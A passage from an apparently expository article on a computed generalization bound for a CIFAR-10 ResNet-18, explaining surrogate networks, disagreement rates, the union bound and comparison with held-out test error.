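The 99 per cent is a probability over the draw of the images. Bazinet and colleagues set aside a random 10 per cent of the 50,000 training images (5,000) for validation and 20 per cent of the rest (9,000) for measuring disagreement, which left 36,000 for training. As with the original test set, the split alone is no basis for conclusions about images outside the pool. The ± is a standard deviation over five runs and is unrelated to the 99 per cent.

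The bound in each of the five rows holds with 99 per cent confidence, so by the union bound, a reader who picks the lowest after seeing all five should have 95 per cent confidence in it.

**The risk.** The bound applies to the one ResNet-18 that training produced, without compression or added randomness. Many published bounds apply instead to a randomised, compressed or surrogate network. *Escaping Parameter Space* compares earlier results with its own and lists which kind of network each one covers, including the original. It takes the earlier figures from their publications instead of rerunning the methods, so the lowest number in such a comparison need not belong to the best method.

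**Where the 17.36 comes from.** The surrogate in the first row was trained on a random part of the data, so the remaining training images serve as an ordinary test set for it. The last row shows how much looser the bound gets when the method chooses the subset by looking at the data, because the bound must then cover every subset the method could have chosen. In the simplest version of the theorem, if the method chooses 10,000 of 36,000 images, the bound is the error on the other 26,000 plus about 64 percentage points.

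The disagreement accounts for much of the rest. For the compressed network, the limit on the surrogate's own error is 20.15 per cent, and disagreement adds about 15 points. For the randomised network, the limit is 14.04 per cent, and disagreement adds about 14. The sum is loose because it counts some images twice. Suppose that out of 100 images, the ResNet-18 gets 6 wrong and the surrogate 15, with 5 in common. They disagree on the 10 that only the surrogate gets wrong, the 1 that only the ResNet-18 gets wrong and, say, 2 of the 5 shared errors, where they give different wrong answers. The limit is then 15 + 13 = 28, although the ResNet-18 makes only 6 errors.

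Barz and Denzler did not look for duplicates within the training set, but some images used to measure disagreement probably have near-copies among the images used for training. Both networks are likely to classify those images correctly and so agree on them. If 3 per cent of the images used to measure disagreement had near-copies, and the networks agreed on all of them, a measured disagreement rate of 14 per cent would mean a rate of about 14.4 per cent on the rest. That difference is small compared with the looseness of the bound.

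The bound passes the lookup-table check. A table of random labels and a surrogate that had learned nothing would both be wrong on about 90 per cent of new images, so the limit on the surrogate's error alone would be at least about 90 per cent.

**Comparison with held-out images.** An error of 5.84 per cent on the usual 10,000-image test set gives an upper limit of 6.4 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The bound of 17.36 per cent is nearly three times as high, though a bound based on the size of the network's weights came out at 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent. Computing the 17.36 per cent bound did not require labels for the 9,000 pictures, but for CIFAR-10 those labels exist. Scoring the ResNet-18 on them directly would give a limit of just under 6.5 per cent if its error there is also 5.84 per cent. The method is useful where new images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

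If the CIFAR-10 images are independent draws, within each class, from a population of filtered web pictures in which the classes are equally common, then a method that fails on at most 1 per cent of such draws puts this ResNet-18's error on that population below 17.4 per cent. The test images give a bound of 6.4 per cent under the same conditions. The replications suggest that the error on newly collected pictures, even those gathered by the same procedure, could be several percentage points higher than either measurement of the network on the old images.
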